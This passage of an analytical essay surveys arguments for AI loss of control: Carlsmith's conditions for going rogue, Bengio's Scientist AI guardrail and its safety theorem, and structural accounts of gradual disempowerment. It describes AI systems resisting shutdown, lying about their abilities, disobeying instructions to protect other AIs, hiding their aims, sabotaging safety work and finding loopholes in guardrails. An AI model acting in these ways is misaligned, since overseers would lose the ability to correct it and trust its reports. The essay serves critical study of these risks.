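In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* (2025), Carlsmith says that an AI has "gone rogue" if it seeks power in ways that neither its users nor its designers intended, for example by resisting shutdown or lying about its abilities. *Loss of control* is the extreme case, in which rogue AIs become the dominant actors on the planet. They could hold all the power while still fighting among themselves. People would solve the alignment problem if they built superintelligent agents and could safely obtain the main benefits without losing control. They could also avoid the problem by not building such agents, or handle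 it by using them only for restricted tasks.

Carlsmith still excludes some of the cases he excluded in 2021. He does not count people voluntarily handing power to AI as loss of control, though he warns that it can make going rogue much easier, since an AI that already runs the police and the army needs to seize very little.

The second essay, *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?* (2025), revises the argument's main support, instrumental convergence. Carlsmith admits that he had left the idea "too amorphous" in some earlier work. An AI can have some reason to seek power but more reason to behave. He therefore sets out three kinds of condition for an AI to go rogue. It must choose its actions by planning and consider going rogue as an option; it must care about results far enough ahead to make use of the power; and going rogue must be its best option overall.

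Carlsmith explains the last condition with diagrams, but a formula can express most of it. Let p be the chance that an attempt succeeds, A the value of the power gained, I the AI's reluctance to do what success requires, F how bad it considers failure, and S how satisfied it is with behaving well. It should go rogue when

p × (A − I) − (1 − p) × F > S.

His example is an employee who could steal $10 million from her company and would then have to live on the run. He gives her an even chance of getting away with it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that A is 100, I is 30, F is 80 and S is 10. The left side comes to −5, so she keeps her job. If she were 99 per cent sure of success, it would be about 68, and she would steal the money.

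Carlsmith thinks this explains why the classic argument seemed so simple. Writers such as Bostrom imagined an AI with a decisive strategic advantage. Such an AI would have little reason to fear failure and could choose whichever route to power it disliked least. A weaker AI has to consider what it might lose if it fails. People can therefore make it safer by limiting its options as well as by shaping its motives, much as societies prevent theft both by making it difficult and by teaching children that it is wrong.

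Carlsmith does not find this very reassuring. He expects AI development to lead to what he calls a *global vulnerability condition*, in which people stay in control only if AIs choose not to seek power or active safeguards stop them. He suggests that talk of a "first critical try" can be read as a claim that humanity will enter such a condition. Summarizing the sixth essay in his introduction to the series, he describes the core problem in almost the same terms as MIRI. An AI that behaves well when it has no real chance of going rogue must also behave well the first time it has one. Carlsmith is more hopeful than MIRI that researchers could learn to predict whether it will. He thinks AIs with rather alien motives could still be safe if they followed instructions well enough in the dangerous situations.

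The essays also change how his original calculation looks. In the second, he says that existing AI agents already meet many of his conditions on planning and motivation, and that companies are trying to build agents that meet more of them. Suppose someone now treats the first two premises of 2021 as certain and leaves the other four probabilities alone. The product becomes

0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.10.

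On Carlsmith's original numbers, the risk roughly doubles assuming that APS systems are possible and people have strong incentives to build them, even without any more pessimism about alignment.

When Carlsmith left for Anthropic in November 2025 to help design the character of its AI model Claude, he wrote that working out his plan in detail had made him more worried. As he summarises it, the plan relies either on the luck that aligning superintelligence won't need major scientific advances made quickly, or on weaker AIs making those advances. In the second case, people would find it increasingly hard to check the AIs' work, and some of the AIs might be trying to sabotage it. He concluded that neither Anthropic nor anyone else had an adequate plan. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), the tenth essay, examines one response, which is for developers and governments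 to hold back AI capabilities when safety requires it, and how they could do so.

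## Bengio: capable AI with goals of its own escapes human control

Carlsmith now helps design a trustworthy character for an AI agent, whereas Yoshua Bengio would rather build an AI with no goals of its own. Bengio won the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for his work on neural networks, and took up AI safety late in his career. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, he said he had known the arguments about loss of control for more than a decade, but had assumed the danger was far off and had wanted to feel good about his work. The release of ChatGPT changed his mind, and he is now scientific director of LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal.

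*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) sets out Bengio's case at length. AI companies are trying to build generalist agents that would plan and act on their own across almost everything people do. The usual training methods can give such agents goals that nobody chose. The agents would then have reason to resist being switched off, because staying on helps achieve almost any goal (instrumental convergence), and a capable enough agent would succeed.

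### Three conditions for danger

*The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), a non-technical account that Bengio co-wrote, says that agency depends on three things. *Intelligence* is the ability to learn, remember and reason. *Affordances* are the actions open to a system. A bathroom scale can only display a weight, while a language model with internet access can send emails and run code. *Goal-directedness* means preferring some outcomes to others and acting accordingly, as a chess engine prefers winning to losing.

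Dangerous agency requires intelligence, goals and the ability to act on the world. A person with locked-in syndrome may be brilliant and want many things, but has almost no way to act. A perfect simulation of physics could predict where an apple will fall, but would have no preference about where it lands.

People could therefore reduce the danger by removing any one of the three, but Bengio has reasons to concentrate on goals. Limiting intelligence would make AI much less useful. Bengio and colleagues think that narrow systems, expert in one field and ignorant of hacking and persuasion, would be much safer, but they warn that several narrow agents could combine their skills. Affordances are hard to limit, because even a system confined to one computer can influence the people who read its answers. With internet access it could do far more, since even the leader of an organisation could now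 do the whole job remotely.

Unwanted goals can enter at two stages of training. In the first, developers train language models to imitate text that people wrote, and Bengio thinks the models pick up human drives from it, including self-preservation. He points to "peer-preservation", in which models have disobeyed instructions in order to protect other AIs from shutdown. He finds this hard to explain as a way of earning reward, but a person might well do it. The evidence is only suggestive, because a model playing a loyal comrade might do the same without any lasting goal.

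Developers then use reinforcement learning, and here Bengio's worry is close to Christiano's. The reward may not capture what people want, which he calls *goal misspecification*. An AI told to make deadly diseases less common could succeed by eliminating all life. Even with a correct reward, an AI can learn the wrong goal, which he calls *goal misgeneralisation*. In one experiment, researchers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin that usually lay at the end of a video-game level. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the end of the level. A more capable agent might take control of the mechanism that delivers its reward, and would then have to stop people from taking it back.

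An agent too weak to win a conflict with humanity might strike a deal with people or hide its aims. Bengio and colleagues expect such a deal to last only while neither side could be sure of winning. They compare superintelligent agents to an invasive species, because developers design these agents to do what people do now. Friendly AIs might not be enough to protect people. If a hostile AI released an engineered virus, friendly ones might design a vaccine quickly, but clinical trials and manufacturing would still take months or years.

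This argument does not depend on a sudden takeoff or a single winner, though Bengio and his co-authors think that AI research done by AI could leave little time between moderate and severe risks. Like Barak, they doubt that there will be a definite "AGI moment", and they expect the risk to grow as skills such as persuasion and hacking improve.

### Precaution in place of a high probability

Bengio prefers not to give a probability of disaster, unlike Yudkowsky, who is nearly certain of it, and Carlsmith, who multiplied six probabilities to estimate it. When 80,000 Hours reminded Bengio that in 2023 he had put the chance of doom at 20 per cent, he said he would rather "stay out of the p(doom) game", because nobody has the scientific data to calculate such a figure.

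He relies instead on the *precautionary principle*, under which people should avoid an action that might do extremely severe harm if they cannot establish how likely the harm is. Bengio and colleagues point out that people have applied it to geoengineering and to experiments that make viruses more dangerous. With AI, the harm could be human extinction, and respected experts disagree about how likely that is. Bengio concludes that developers should have to show that superintelligent agents are safe before building them. Showing that the risk was only 2 per cent would refute Yudkowsky but not Bengio, who says that even 1 per cent is unacceptable.

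Not knowing the probability does not justify complacency. Bengio asks whether it is 0.1, 1 or 90 per cent. Someone who gave those three answers equal weight would estimate the risk at about 30 per cent, almost all of it due to the highest answer.

The principle still needs some evidence that the danger is real. The 2025 paper says there are scenarios for losing control "without arguments proving their impossibility", but almost any imaginable disaster meets that standard. It offers better evidence in a survey in which many machine-learning researchers put the chance of catastrophe above 10 per cent, and in experiments in which AI systems deceived people. Bengio is also unclear about how much safety would be enough. In the same interview he said that he would not be happy unless the risk were something like 10⁻²⁰, and that people need about 99.999 per cent safety from deceptive AI. The second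 standard allows a risk of 10⁻⁵, which is a million billion times larger than the first.

Caution also has drawbacks, as Bostrom's 2026 paper stresses. Bengio answers that AI without goals could provide many of the benefits of superintelligent agents, including faster medical research. That would make the drawbacks much smaller, but if he is wrong, he has to defend giving up those benefits. His case for precaution therefore depends partly on whether his alternative works.

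### An AI with no stake in its answers

He calls the alternative *Scientist AI*. Its main part is a predictor, which takes a statement y and some context x and returns the probability that y is true. The ideal answer is the *Bayesian posterior*, the probability that a perfect reasoner would reach by starting from neutral initial beliefs and updating them on all the training data. The predictor is "honest" in the sense that its answers are meant only to approximate this ideal, though they can still be wrong.

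Two features of the training are meant to keep the predictor honest. One is how developers label the data. They record most text as a *communication act*, so "the Earth is flat" becomes "this society stated in 2025 that the Earth is flat". They use a separate factual form for proofs, measurements and the outputs of computer programs. When the predictor explains why someone made a claim, it must also estimate whether the claim is true. People can later ask about the world in the factual form and get the predictor's own estimate, whereas an ordinary language model might tell them what a person would say.

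The other feature is *consequence invariance*, which means that no training signal depends on what a prediction causes. Earlier writers imagined an oracle that earned reward for accurate predictions. Bengio points out that such an oracle might lie to get more computing power, or help kill everyone because an empty world is easier to predict. His predictor learns only to explain data that developers have already collected.

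In his earlier essay *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, Bengio wrote that people cannot risk a superintelligence making "confidently wrong predictions" about harm. Scientist AI therefore also serves as a guardrail. Before the system releases an answer, surrounding software uses the same predictor to estimate how much the release would raise the chance of a specified harm, and withholds the answer if the increase is too large. The guardrail can check the actions of other companies' agents in the same way.

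### The safety argument

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, argue mathematically that training is very unlikely to produce a predictor that works towards a hidden goal. They start with a harmful event that the designers choose, such as the system copying itself to an outside server, and call a predictor *dangerous* if using it with its guardrail in place would raise the odds of that event by more than a set limit.

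Their next step is that harm of this kind requires many coordinated errors. A scheming predictor would have to underestimate the risk on many separate questions, always in the direction that helped its plan. In one example, the predictor guards a mental-health chatbot that could gradually harm 100 users, with 100 critical exchanges for each. If one predictor in a hundred made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be

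0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ = 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

Bengio and his co-authors call the figure illustrative and do not assume in the theorem that errors are independent. Real errors could be far from independent, since a single habit of playing down slow psychological harm might produce thousands of them.

The last step concerns what training does to these rare predictors. Training finds rare things all the time. Almost no randomly initialised network can write English, yet trained ones do it easily, because writing English improves their score. The argument therefore compares only predictors with about the same score. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors, at any score, among randomly initialised networks. Let C be the most by which training can multiply that share among predictors with the same score. Then at every stage of training,

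P(the predictor is dangerous) ≤ C × R.

For example, if R is one in a trillion and C is a thousand, the chance is at most one in a billion. Bengio and his co-authors expect C to be small because consequence invariance removes any signal that would reward a predictor for causing the harm.

The inequality follows in a few lines if C exists, so the argument depends mainly on C and R both being small. Neither can be computed directly in practice. Researchers could refute a low estimate of R by finding many dangerous predictors with similar scores, but failing to find any would not prove the estimate right. The comparison is also hard to make for highly capable networks, where it matters most, because randomly initialised networks almost never reach their scores.

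Consequence invariance also has limits. In the paper's example, a number moves one step left or right at a time, partly in response to published predictions. An invariant predictor that pulled the number towards +5 on one side would have to pull it equally towards −5 on the other, so it could not drive the number to +5 from every starting point. It could still drive the number to zero, because zero is its own mirror image.

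The safety case also assumes that nobody has chosen the data or the initial beliefs to steer the result, and that a perfectly honest predictor with its guardrail would be safe over the whole period of use. The second assumption is needed because small risks can accumulate. If each of 1,000 answers raised the log-odds of a disaster by 0.01, and the increases added up, the odds would rise about 22,000-fold.

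The theorem shows that a hidden goal would be unlikely under its assumptions, but nobody has yet shown that a highly capable predictor would satisfy them. The theorem also does not cover honest mistakes, misuse or interactions between several predictors.

### Could prediction produce an agent anyway?

One way this might happen is through predictions that affect what they predict. If voters trusted an AI completely, whichever candidate it predicted would win the election, so its prediction would decide the result, whether or not anyone meant it to. Bengio proposes asking the AI how likely an outcome would be *if* it gave a particular answer, because that probability is definite. When several answers would each come true, separate software chooses among them by rules that people can inspect. Fornasiere and colleagues admit that getting accurate answers to such hypothetical questions is an open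 problem.

A goal might also develop inside the network, where the labelled data and written explanations would not reveal it. This is part of the problem of *eliciting latent knowledge*, which Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described in 2021. The problem is how to make an AI report what it knows when its training rewards it for saying what a person would say. Bengio's system has to reason through statements in ordinary language, and people can ask about any of them. According to a summary of a talk by Bengio, in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, such a system may withhold knowledge, "but it won't lie". Beliefs that it cannot put into words could still stay hidden. Bengio and colleagues accept that they have only partly solved the problem, and rely on the argument that a predictor with a harmful hidden goal would be extremely rare.

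### Agents, competition and time

There might be little demand even for a predictor that never developed goals. Wiblin, who conducted the 80,000 Hours interview, writes that until recently the biggest practical objection to Scientist AI was that people want agents. Bengio's first answer was the guardrail, which companies could add to the agents they already have. In 2026 he proposed turning the predictor itself into an agent. Software would query it for the probability that each possible action would achieve the user's goal without causing harm, and would act on the answers.

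An agent searching for good actions may also find the guardrail's mistakes. If the guardrail wrongly approves one harmful action in 10,000, an agent that considers a million harmful actions will find about a hundred that get through. Bengio argues that developers have no hope of preventing this if someone else trains the agent to defeat the guardrail, but can manage it if they train both together. They would use one network as both agent and guardrail, have it estimate how reliable its answers are, and train the agent to avoid actions on which the guardrail's judgment is uncertain.

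Bengio says that the same kind of mathematics can give the agent the same kind of guarantee. But the 2026 safety paper, published after the interview, leaves the design of such agents to future work. The paper also shows why this step is difficult when it says that defining harm well enough to withstand an AI searching for loopholes would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. The predictor can manage with an imperfect definition because nothing in its training searches for loopholes, but an agent searching for ways to achieve a user's goal could find them. Bengio's best protection is that the system considers several meanings of "harm" and becomes more cautious when they conflict, but this works only if it recognises the meaning that matters.

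The extension also shows what Bengio is willing to revise. In 2025, he and his co-authors called strictly non-agentic AI the safest kind and distinguished useful tools from dangerous competitors by their degree of agency. By 2026 he was prepared to build an agent, provided that people chose its goals and could inspect them. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the danger as AI systems that "quietly become goal-directed" without their designers intending it. In Lakatos's terms, avoiding agents belongs to the protective belt, and the better candidate for the core is the claim that capable AI with goals nobody chose will escape control.

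The remaining objection is that Scientist AI will arrive too late. At the time of the interview, LawZero had raised about $35 million from donors, and Bengio thought that training a full-scale model from scratch would take billions. He expects it to cost about as much as an ordinary model, because it can use the same kinds of network and much of the same data. He would start with small models and with existing ones that LawZero retrains as guardrails, which could reduce the risk and allow more time for the agent. He said that the agent might take years, which may be longer than Christiano's latest forecast allows. The retrained models are therefore the most likely to arrive in time, but retraining an existing model gives up the mathematical guarantee.

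Wiblin also questioned the priorities, arguing that if ordinary fixes could cut the risk from 50 to 10 per cent, they would prevent four times as much expected harm as a perfect design that removed the remaining 10. Bengio answered that people should pursue both, and that his approach would cost a fraction of what the companies already spend. His answer is reasonable as long as the two efforts don't compete for the same few researchers.

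### If AI had no goals of its own

If someone found a reliable way to keep unchosen goals out of capable AI, and every developer used it, the unintended loss of control that Bengio describes would largely disappear. Much of what worries him would remain, because a small group with obedient AI could still watch everyone, shape public opinion and build weapons that no opponent could match. He told 80,000 Hours that a worldwide dictatorship of this kind is now probably more likely than loss of control, because he sees a technical way to avoid loss of control.

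Loss of control would also remain possible if only some developers used the method. Bengio and colleagues admit that anyone could turn an unguarded predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next and telling it what happened. Bengio also worries that people who would like AI to replace humanity could simply remove the guardrail or tell a system to survive on its own. He therefore thinks technical safety must come with international agreements.

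MIRI would probably accept part of this, since it would have little reason to expect a superintelligence that really had no goals to kill everyone. But MIRI would ask how anyone could know that a system had none. Bengio offers a theorem instead of the tests others offer, but the theorem's assumptions about C and R would have to hold in a system more capable than any researchers had studied, and MIRI distrusts that kind of extrapolation. A safe predictor also wouldn't stop another company from building a lethal agent.

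An honest predictor would do much to solve the problem in the first of Christiano's two stories. Officials could ask a system that had never been rewarded for pleasing them whether crime had really fallen. Christiano would presumably want to know whether the system reported everything it knew, a problem he helped to pose and Bengio has only partly solved. He would also have reason to expect influence-seeking AI to spread as long as companies gained more by training agents with reinforcement learning than by giving it up.

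## Accounts that need no misaligned AI

Bengio fears that a few people could use obedient AI to rule everyone else. Some writers think humanity could lose control of its future even if nobody tried to seize power and every AI system did what its owner asked. In these *structural* accounts, the danger comes from how companies, governments and citizens treat one another once machines can do nearly all the work.

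### Companies that nobody can stop

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*, Andrew Critch (2021) tells several stories in which humanity dies out and no single person or machine is responsible. "Multipolar" means that many AI systems or organisations are powerful and none dominates the rest.

In the main story, software companies sell an AI assistant that can do most of a manager's job. Firms that use it make decisions faster and win business from those that don't, so it spreads through almost every industry. Highly automated firms in construction, materials and utilities begin to trade mainly with one another, and within a few years they have replaced nearly all their staff, on generous terms. People get plenty of cheap goods, so courts that look for harm to consumers find none. By the time everyone sees that the firms' aims are incompatible with human survival, the factories are well defended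 and people depend on them. The firms keep producing until they have used up things that people need and machines don't, such as drinking water and farmland.

Critch then changes the details. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, governments demand detailed reports from firms, but countries with looser rules attract more firms and boom, so the stricter countries loosen their rules or fall behind. The ending stays the same because competition favours faster producers, regardless of which jobs they automate first.

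Critch calls this a *robust agent-agnostic process*. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person catches up. It hardly matters who is in front. Persuading the whole group to eat elsewhere can be easier than persuading one member. Critch thinks that aligning or shutting down one AI company might likewise achieve little, and that people also need to reduce the competitive pressure on all AI companies.

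Christiano and Kosoy doubted that the stories work without misaligned AI. Critch writes that the firms' "true objectives" are opaque networks of parameters shaped by training, which sounds like ordinary misalignment. Christiano asked why an aligned firm would ever stop serving its shareholders. Such a firm could compete as hard as any other and still let its shareholders decide how to spend the proceeds. Competition explains why firms would produce so much, but not why no human would receive the profits.

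Critch answered that alignment comes in degrees. In his story, a company's board at first meets regularly with its automated chief executive to correct its decisions. The meetings slow the firm down, so the board tells the AI to act without them. The AI may warn that it will then serve the board less well, but it obeys. Every board wishes the others would slow down too, but none manages to arrange it. Critch pointed out that 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is almost zero, whereas 1 would stay at 1. That comparison matters only if small errors compound and nobody corrects them, but the story gives a reason why nobody would. This version is more convincing than the original. It needs no AI that deceives anyone or starts out with bad goals, although by the end the machines have drifted far from what people want.

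### When institutions stop needing people

Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, begin by explaining why institutions serve people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. People can strike, emigrate or refuse orders, so an institution that treats them badly usually loses something it needs. If AI can do the same work more cheaply, people lose much of this power, even if the laws stay the same and no AI disobeys.

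The paper follows the process through the economy, culture and the state. AI first replaces workers and later the people who make economic decisions. It produces more and more of what people read and watch, and it takes over the administration of government. Changes in one area make changes in the others harder to reverse. For example, companies can spend AI profits on political influence, and a state that can shape public opinion with AI makes it harder for citizens to organise against the companies or the state. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions would not be enough, and that nobody has a plausible plan for stopping the process.

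Taxation is the clearest example. Let L be the share of national income that goes to workers, a the tax rate on wages and c the rate on income from capital. The government's revenue, as a share of national income, is

R = a × L + c × (1 − L).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the tax rate on wages, a, is 40 per cent, the rate on other income, c, is 20 per cent, and workers receive 60 per cent of national income. Revenue is then 32 per cent of national income, and three quarters of it comes from wages. If AI reduces the workers' share to 10 per cent, revenue falls to 22 per cent.

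The government's first problem is therefore a budget shortfall. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) models this effect for the 27 countries of the European Union, most of which tax labour more heavily than capital, and finds that automation worsens deficits by lowering labour's share of income. In its baseline model, wages rise even as that share falls. People could become less important to the state while their pay rose, and might see little reason to object.

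If the government in the example now raises its tax on capital to about 31 per cent, it recovers the lost revenue, but wages supply only an eighth of the total. A strike by a tenth of the workforce would once have cost the government at least 7.5 per cent of its revenue, but would now cost it 1.25 per cent in wage taxes. Schools and hospitals used to help pay for themselves by producing healthy, skilled taxpayers, but now they mostly cost money. If AI also does the work of the police and the army, the government no longer needs people to carry out its orders. Citizens can still vote, but they have fewer ways to make a government respect the result.

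Several writers compare such a state to one that depends on oil revenue. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine call the danger the "intelligence curse", after the "resource curse" that is supposed to make countries rich in oil or minerals less democratic and less developed. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) summarises their argument that owners of capital could produce wealth by renting AI workers, much as they now extract it from the ground. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) uses the same comparison to argue that governments should start taxing AI use before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens.

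That paper overstates its case in claiming that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Saudi Arabia and Oman are fairly prosperous. This makes them a better warning, because their citizens get a share of the oil money but no power to remove their rulers. Norway, by contrast, was a democracy long before it found oil and has remained one, so good institutions can survive a windfall. But Norway still needs its workers, and no country yet has a government that needs hardly any.

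The state might not receive the money. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) models the United Kingdom and finds that ordinary corporate tax would miss almost all the profits from AI, because companies would pay them out as tax-deductible licence fees, largely to foreign owners. Britain would need a levy on AI revenue or a tax on the fees as they left the country. Without one, its government might be poor and dependent on a few foreign firms, rather than rich enough not to need its people. Citizens would lose influence either way, but a poor government would be their ally, since it would also want to resist the firms.

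These economic models support the first half of the argument, that automation could change where a state's money comes from, but they do not test whether governments would then neglect their citizens. The process might also be less gradual than its name suggests. In the formal model of *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), firms that mix people and machines reduce their human share smoothly as AI improves. But if every firm is either all human or all machine, a small improvement in AI can eliminate the human firms at once.

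The evidence about culture comes from how people use chatbots. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks for signs in real conversations that relying on an AI could leave people with less control over their own beliefs and choices. It does not treat deferring to an AI as a problem in itself. It suggests that people will compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with AI acting alone. If those teams are more productive but their work reflects human values less well, important work could drift away from what people want. This is a plausible first step toward people losing power over the economy or the state, but someone who lets a chatbot write a message to a partner has not lost any of that power.

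### Damage that accumulates until something breaks

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh introduces two terms that separate these accounts from older ones. A risk is *decisive* if an abrupt, large-scale event would cause extinction or an unrecoverable decline, as when a superintelligence turns the world into paperclips. A risk is *accumulative* if many smaller disruptions weaken society over time, until a triggering event causes a collapse from which it can't recover. She compares the second kind to climate change, in which individually minor emissions become significant in total.

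Her main scenario takes place in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake videos have destroyed trust in the news, and governments watch almost everyone. None of these problems is fatal alone. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash, people can't agree on a response because they no longer believe any source of information, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

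The scenario does not require any AI to have goals of its own. Much of the danger comes from deliberate misuse by people, such as criminals who break into household devices, terrorists who design pathogens, and whoever launches the cyberattack. Critch's and Kulveit's accounts do not require such misuse. They do not require a sudden collapse either, because people could lose control of a society that still worked very well.

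Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and points to how quickly Covid-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic shows how a collapse could spread, but the world recovered from it, so her account needs a further reason to think that survivors could never rebuild.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises Kasirzadeh, as well as Kulveit and colleagues, for describing a society that moves towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He argues that every change in their scenarios reinforces the danger. He expects people to react to AI before it arrives, by organising, resisting and perhaps fighting one another, which could change or reverse society's course.

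Jedlička is right that a forecast should include resistance, but the structural accounts already include some. Kasirzadeh describes citizens who resist surveillance and provoke more of it. In one of Critch's stories, people ask their governments to shut the automated firms down, and the governments find they could do so only through civil war. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that resistance works while institutions still need people, so its timing matters. Jedlička's argument gives more reason to doubt that disempowerment is inevitable than that it is possible.

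### Premises dropped and premises added

The structural accounts drop three premises of the older case: that an AI wants power, that it deceives its developers, and that there is a first critical try. Dropping the third makes the accounts harder to defend, because if the danger grows over years and in plain sight, people have many chances to notice and correct it. The accounts must then explain why people would fail each time.

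According to these accounts, competition keeps any company or country from stopping alone, because a company that keeps its human managers loses customers and a country that keeps strict rules loses companies. They might all prefer a slower transition, but they can't agree on one or trust each other to keep to it. The accounts also depend on the strong economic forecast that AI will replace people in nearly every role that gives them influence.

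Competition is the core of Critch's account by the removal test. If firms could make and enforce an agreement to slow down, the disasters in his stories would be averted early on. The core claim of Kulveit and colleagues is that institutions serve people largely because they need people. If laws, habits or ownership would keep institutions serving people anyway, AI could do all the work without taking control away from anyone.

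Christiano's story of AI that optimizes for what people can measure is about misalignment, because the AI systems in it lie to their users and resist correction. It resembles the accounts in this section in that it unfolds gradually and competition keeps people from opting out.

### Would an aligned AI warn its owner?

The owner of an aligned AI could ask it where events were heading, and would change course if it answered that the present one would leave the owner powerless. Christiano and Kosoy made versions of this objection to Critch in 2021, and other critics have since made it to Kulveit and colleagues. The objection assumes very little goodwill, because self-interest would lead shareholders to use AI to keep their companies and presidents to use it to keep their countries. Aligned AI could also help them negotiate agreements they had failed to reach without it.

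One defender of the paper replied with a simple model of two teams. Team A tells its AI to make the team as powerful as possible by the end of the week. Team B does the same, but adds that its human members must stay in charge. If only the more powerful team survives, it will be Team A, whose people have given up control.

A critic answered that B's AI could pursue power just as hard as A's and leave its owners to decide later what to do with it. In the meantime it would only have to keep them alive, and feeding the whole of humanity costs about 1 per cent of world output. Where alignment was still unsolved, the critic accepted that caution would cost more. Suppose B's lead over A is equally likely to be anything from minus three months to plus three, and B spends an extra month on safety, which gives it an even chance of success. B must now start more than a month ahead, so its chance of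 winning with its people in control is

(2/6) × (1/2) = 1/6,

compared with one half if alignment cost nothing. That is a large loss, but B suffers it only once.

Much depends on whether the cost stops there. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that A's wealth grows by 30 per cent a year. If keeping people in charge slows B's growth by one percentage point, B takes about 90 years to fall to half of A's size, which leaves plenty of time to negotiate. If it slows growth by ten points, that takes less than nine years. Critch and the paper's defenders expect a continuing cost, because people think slowly and the machines must wait while they check each decision. Their critics think people could check a few important decisions and leave the rest to AI.

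Defenders also ask whose wishes the AI would follow. If a government's AI is loyal to the state as an institution, there may be no one it has to obey, but if it is loyal to the president, the president becomes enormously powerful. An ordinary citizen might ask an AI for advice and learn that only drastic political reform would help, but the AI might refuse to help organise that reform because its overseers work for the government. People also ignore good advice, and an AI that respects their wish not to be contradicted may let them do so.

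These replies are strong when applied to most of humanity but weak for the AI's owners. Someone with a large share in an AI company would have the motive and the means to keep control of it. Critics have asked for a concrete account of how every human owner could lose the profits, and the defenders have not supplied a convincing one. One of Kulveit's co-authors expected AI's lack of legal rights to be the first safeguard to fail. That would at least provide an explanation, since machines that could own property would not need human shareholders.

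*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that all humans could lose power even if alignment is solved, but guesses that this is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. The ranking is plausible, though the number is only a guess. Everyone loses power only if every owner of a powerful AI loses control of it, whereas power becomes concentrated if a few keep control and the rest of humanity loses it.

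The same essay argues that handing decisions to AI could be a very good outcome, because aligned AI might be wiser and less selfish than the people it replaced. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) offers a way to tell the good cases from the bad. It notes that people could keep formal authority after losing real influence, and treats that loss as existential only if they have also permanently lost the means to reverse it. By that standard, letting AI run the tax office is not an existential loss if voters can take the job back. The standard is less useful for judging a permanent oligarchy, because it doesn't specify how influence should be divided among people. If a thousand people controlled every AI, humans would still be in control in a sense, but nearly everyone would have lost what Kulveit and colleagues want to protect.

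AI companies include this kind of danger in their plans but have done little technical work on it. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which describes Google DeepMind's approach, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) list structural risk as one of four areas, along with misuse, misalignment and mistakes. They define it as harm from interactions among many people, organisations or AI systems that changing one person's behaviour or one system's alignment would not have prevented. They concentrate on misuse and misalignment and leave structural risks out of the paper's scope, because each often needs its own solution and new norms or institutions, which a single developer can't easily create. They think alignment research could still help indirectly, since regulators could require companies to train AI towards standards too vague to write down as precise rules. That would be useful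 if governments still had reason to regulate on their citizens' behalf.

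## Which cases depend on the claim that capable systems pursue goals coherently

Unlike the structural accounts, the other five cases rely on some form of the premise that a highly capable AI will be a *consequentialist agent*, one that chooses its actions for their expected effects on the world. The premise also holds that the AI will do this consistently enough to keep pursuing a goal when people get in its way. A chess engine behaves like this within a game, but that is no reason to expect every capable system to do so.

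One reason to expect capable systems to pursue goals coherently is that customers pay for results, so developers train AI to achieve them. Another reason, which writers on AI safety call the *coherence argument*, starts from the nature of rational choice. If this argument worked, any sufficiently intelligent system would pursue goals coherently, however people had built it.

### From the money pump to expected utility

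Imagine an agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay a dollar for each swap. It starts with A and $100. A trader offers it C in return for A and a dollar, then B for C and a dollar, and finally A for B and a dollar. The agent accepts each time, and now has A again but only $97. After 33 rounds it has A and one dollar.

In a *money pump*, an agent pays for something it could have kept for free, even though it knew in advance what choices it would face. Johan Gustafsson uses such cases in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) to argue that certain patterns of preference are irrational.

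The argument's other ingredient is a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s. It concerns preferences among *lotteries*, which give each possible outcome some probability, and it assumes four things:

- *Completeness*: given any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- *Transitivity*: if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
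- *Independence*: if it prefers X to Y, it prefers any gamble that might yield X to the same gamble with Y in X's place.
- *Continuity*: if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some gambles between X and Z are better than Y and others are worse.

An agent's preferences meet these conditions if and only if there is a way to give every outcome x a number u(x), its *utility*, so that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility,

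EU = p₁ × u(x₁) + p₂ × u(x₂) + …

where each p is the probability of an outcome. To see where the numbers come from, give the best outcome a utility of 1 and the worst 0. If the agent is indifferent between some middling outcome and a 60 per cent chance of the best, with the worst otherwise, the middling outcome has a utility of 0.6. The agent will then keep the middling outcome if someone offers it a 50 per cent chance of the best, but give it up for a 70 per cent chance.

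Neither exploitation nor AI appears in the theorem, so using it to argue that AI is dangerous requires three further claims. The first is that an advanced AI would not let anyone exploit it, the second is that an agent nobody can exploit must maximize expected utility, and the third is that such an agent will pursue goals in the world. The AI would then have reason to gather resources and resist shutdown. Critics have attacked the second and third claims.

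### Shah's twitching robot

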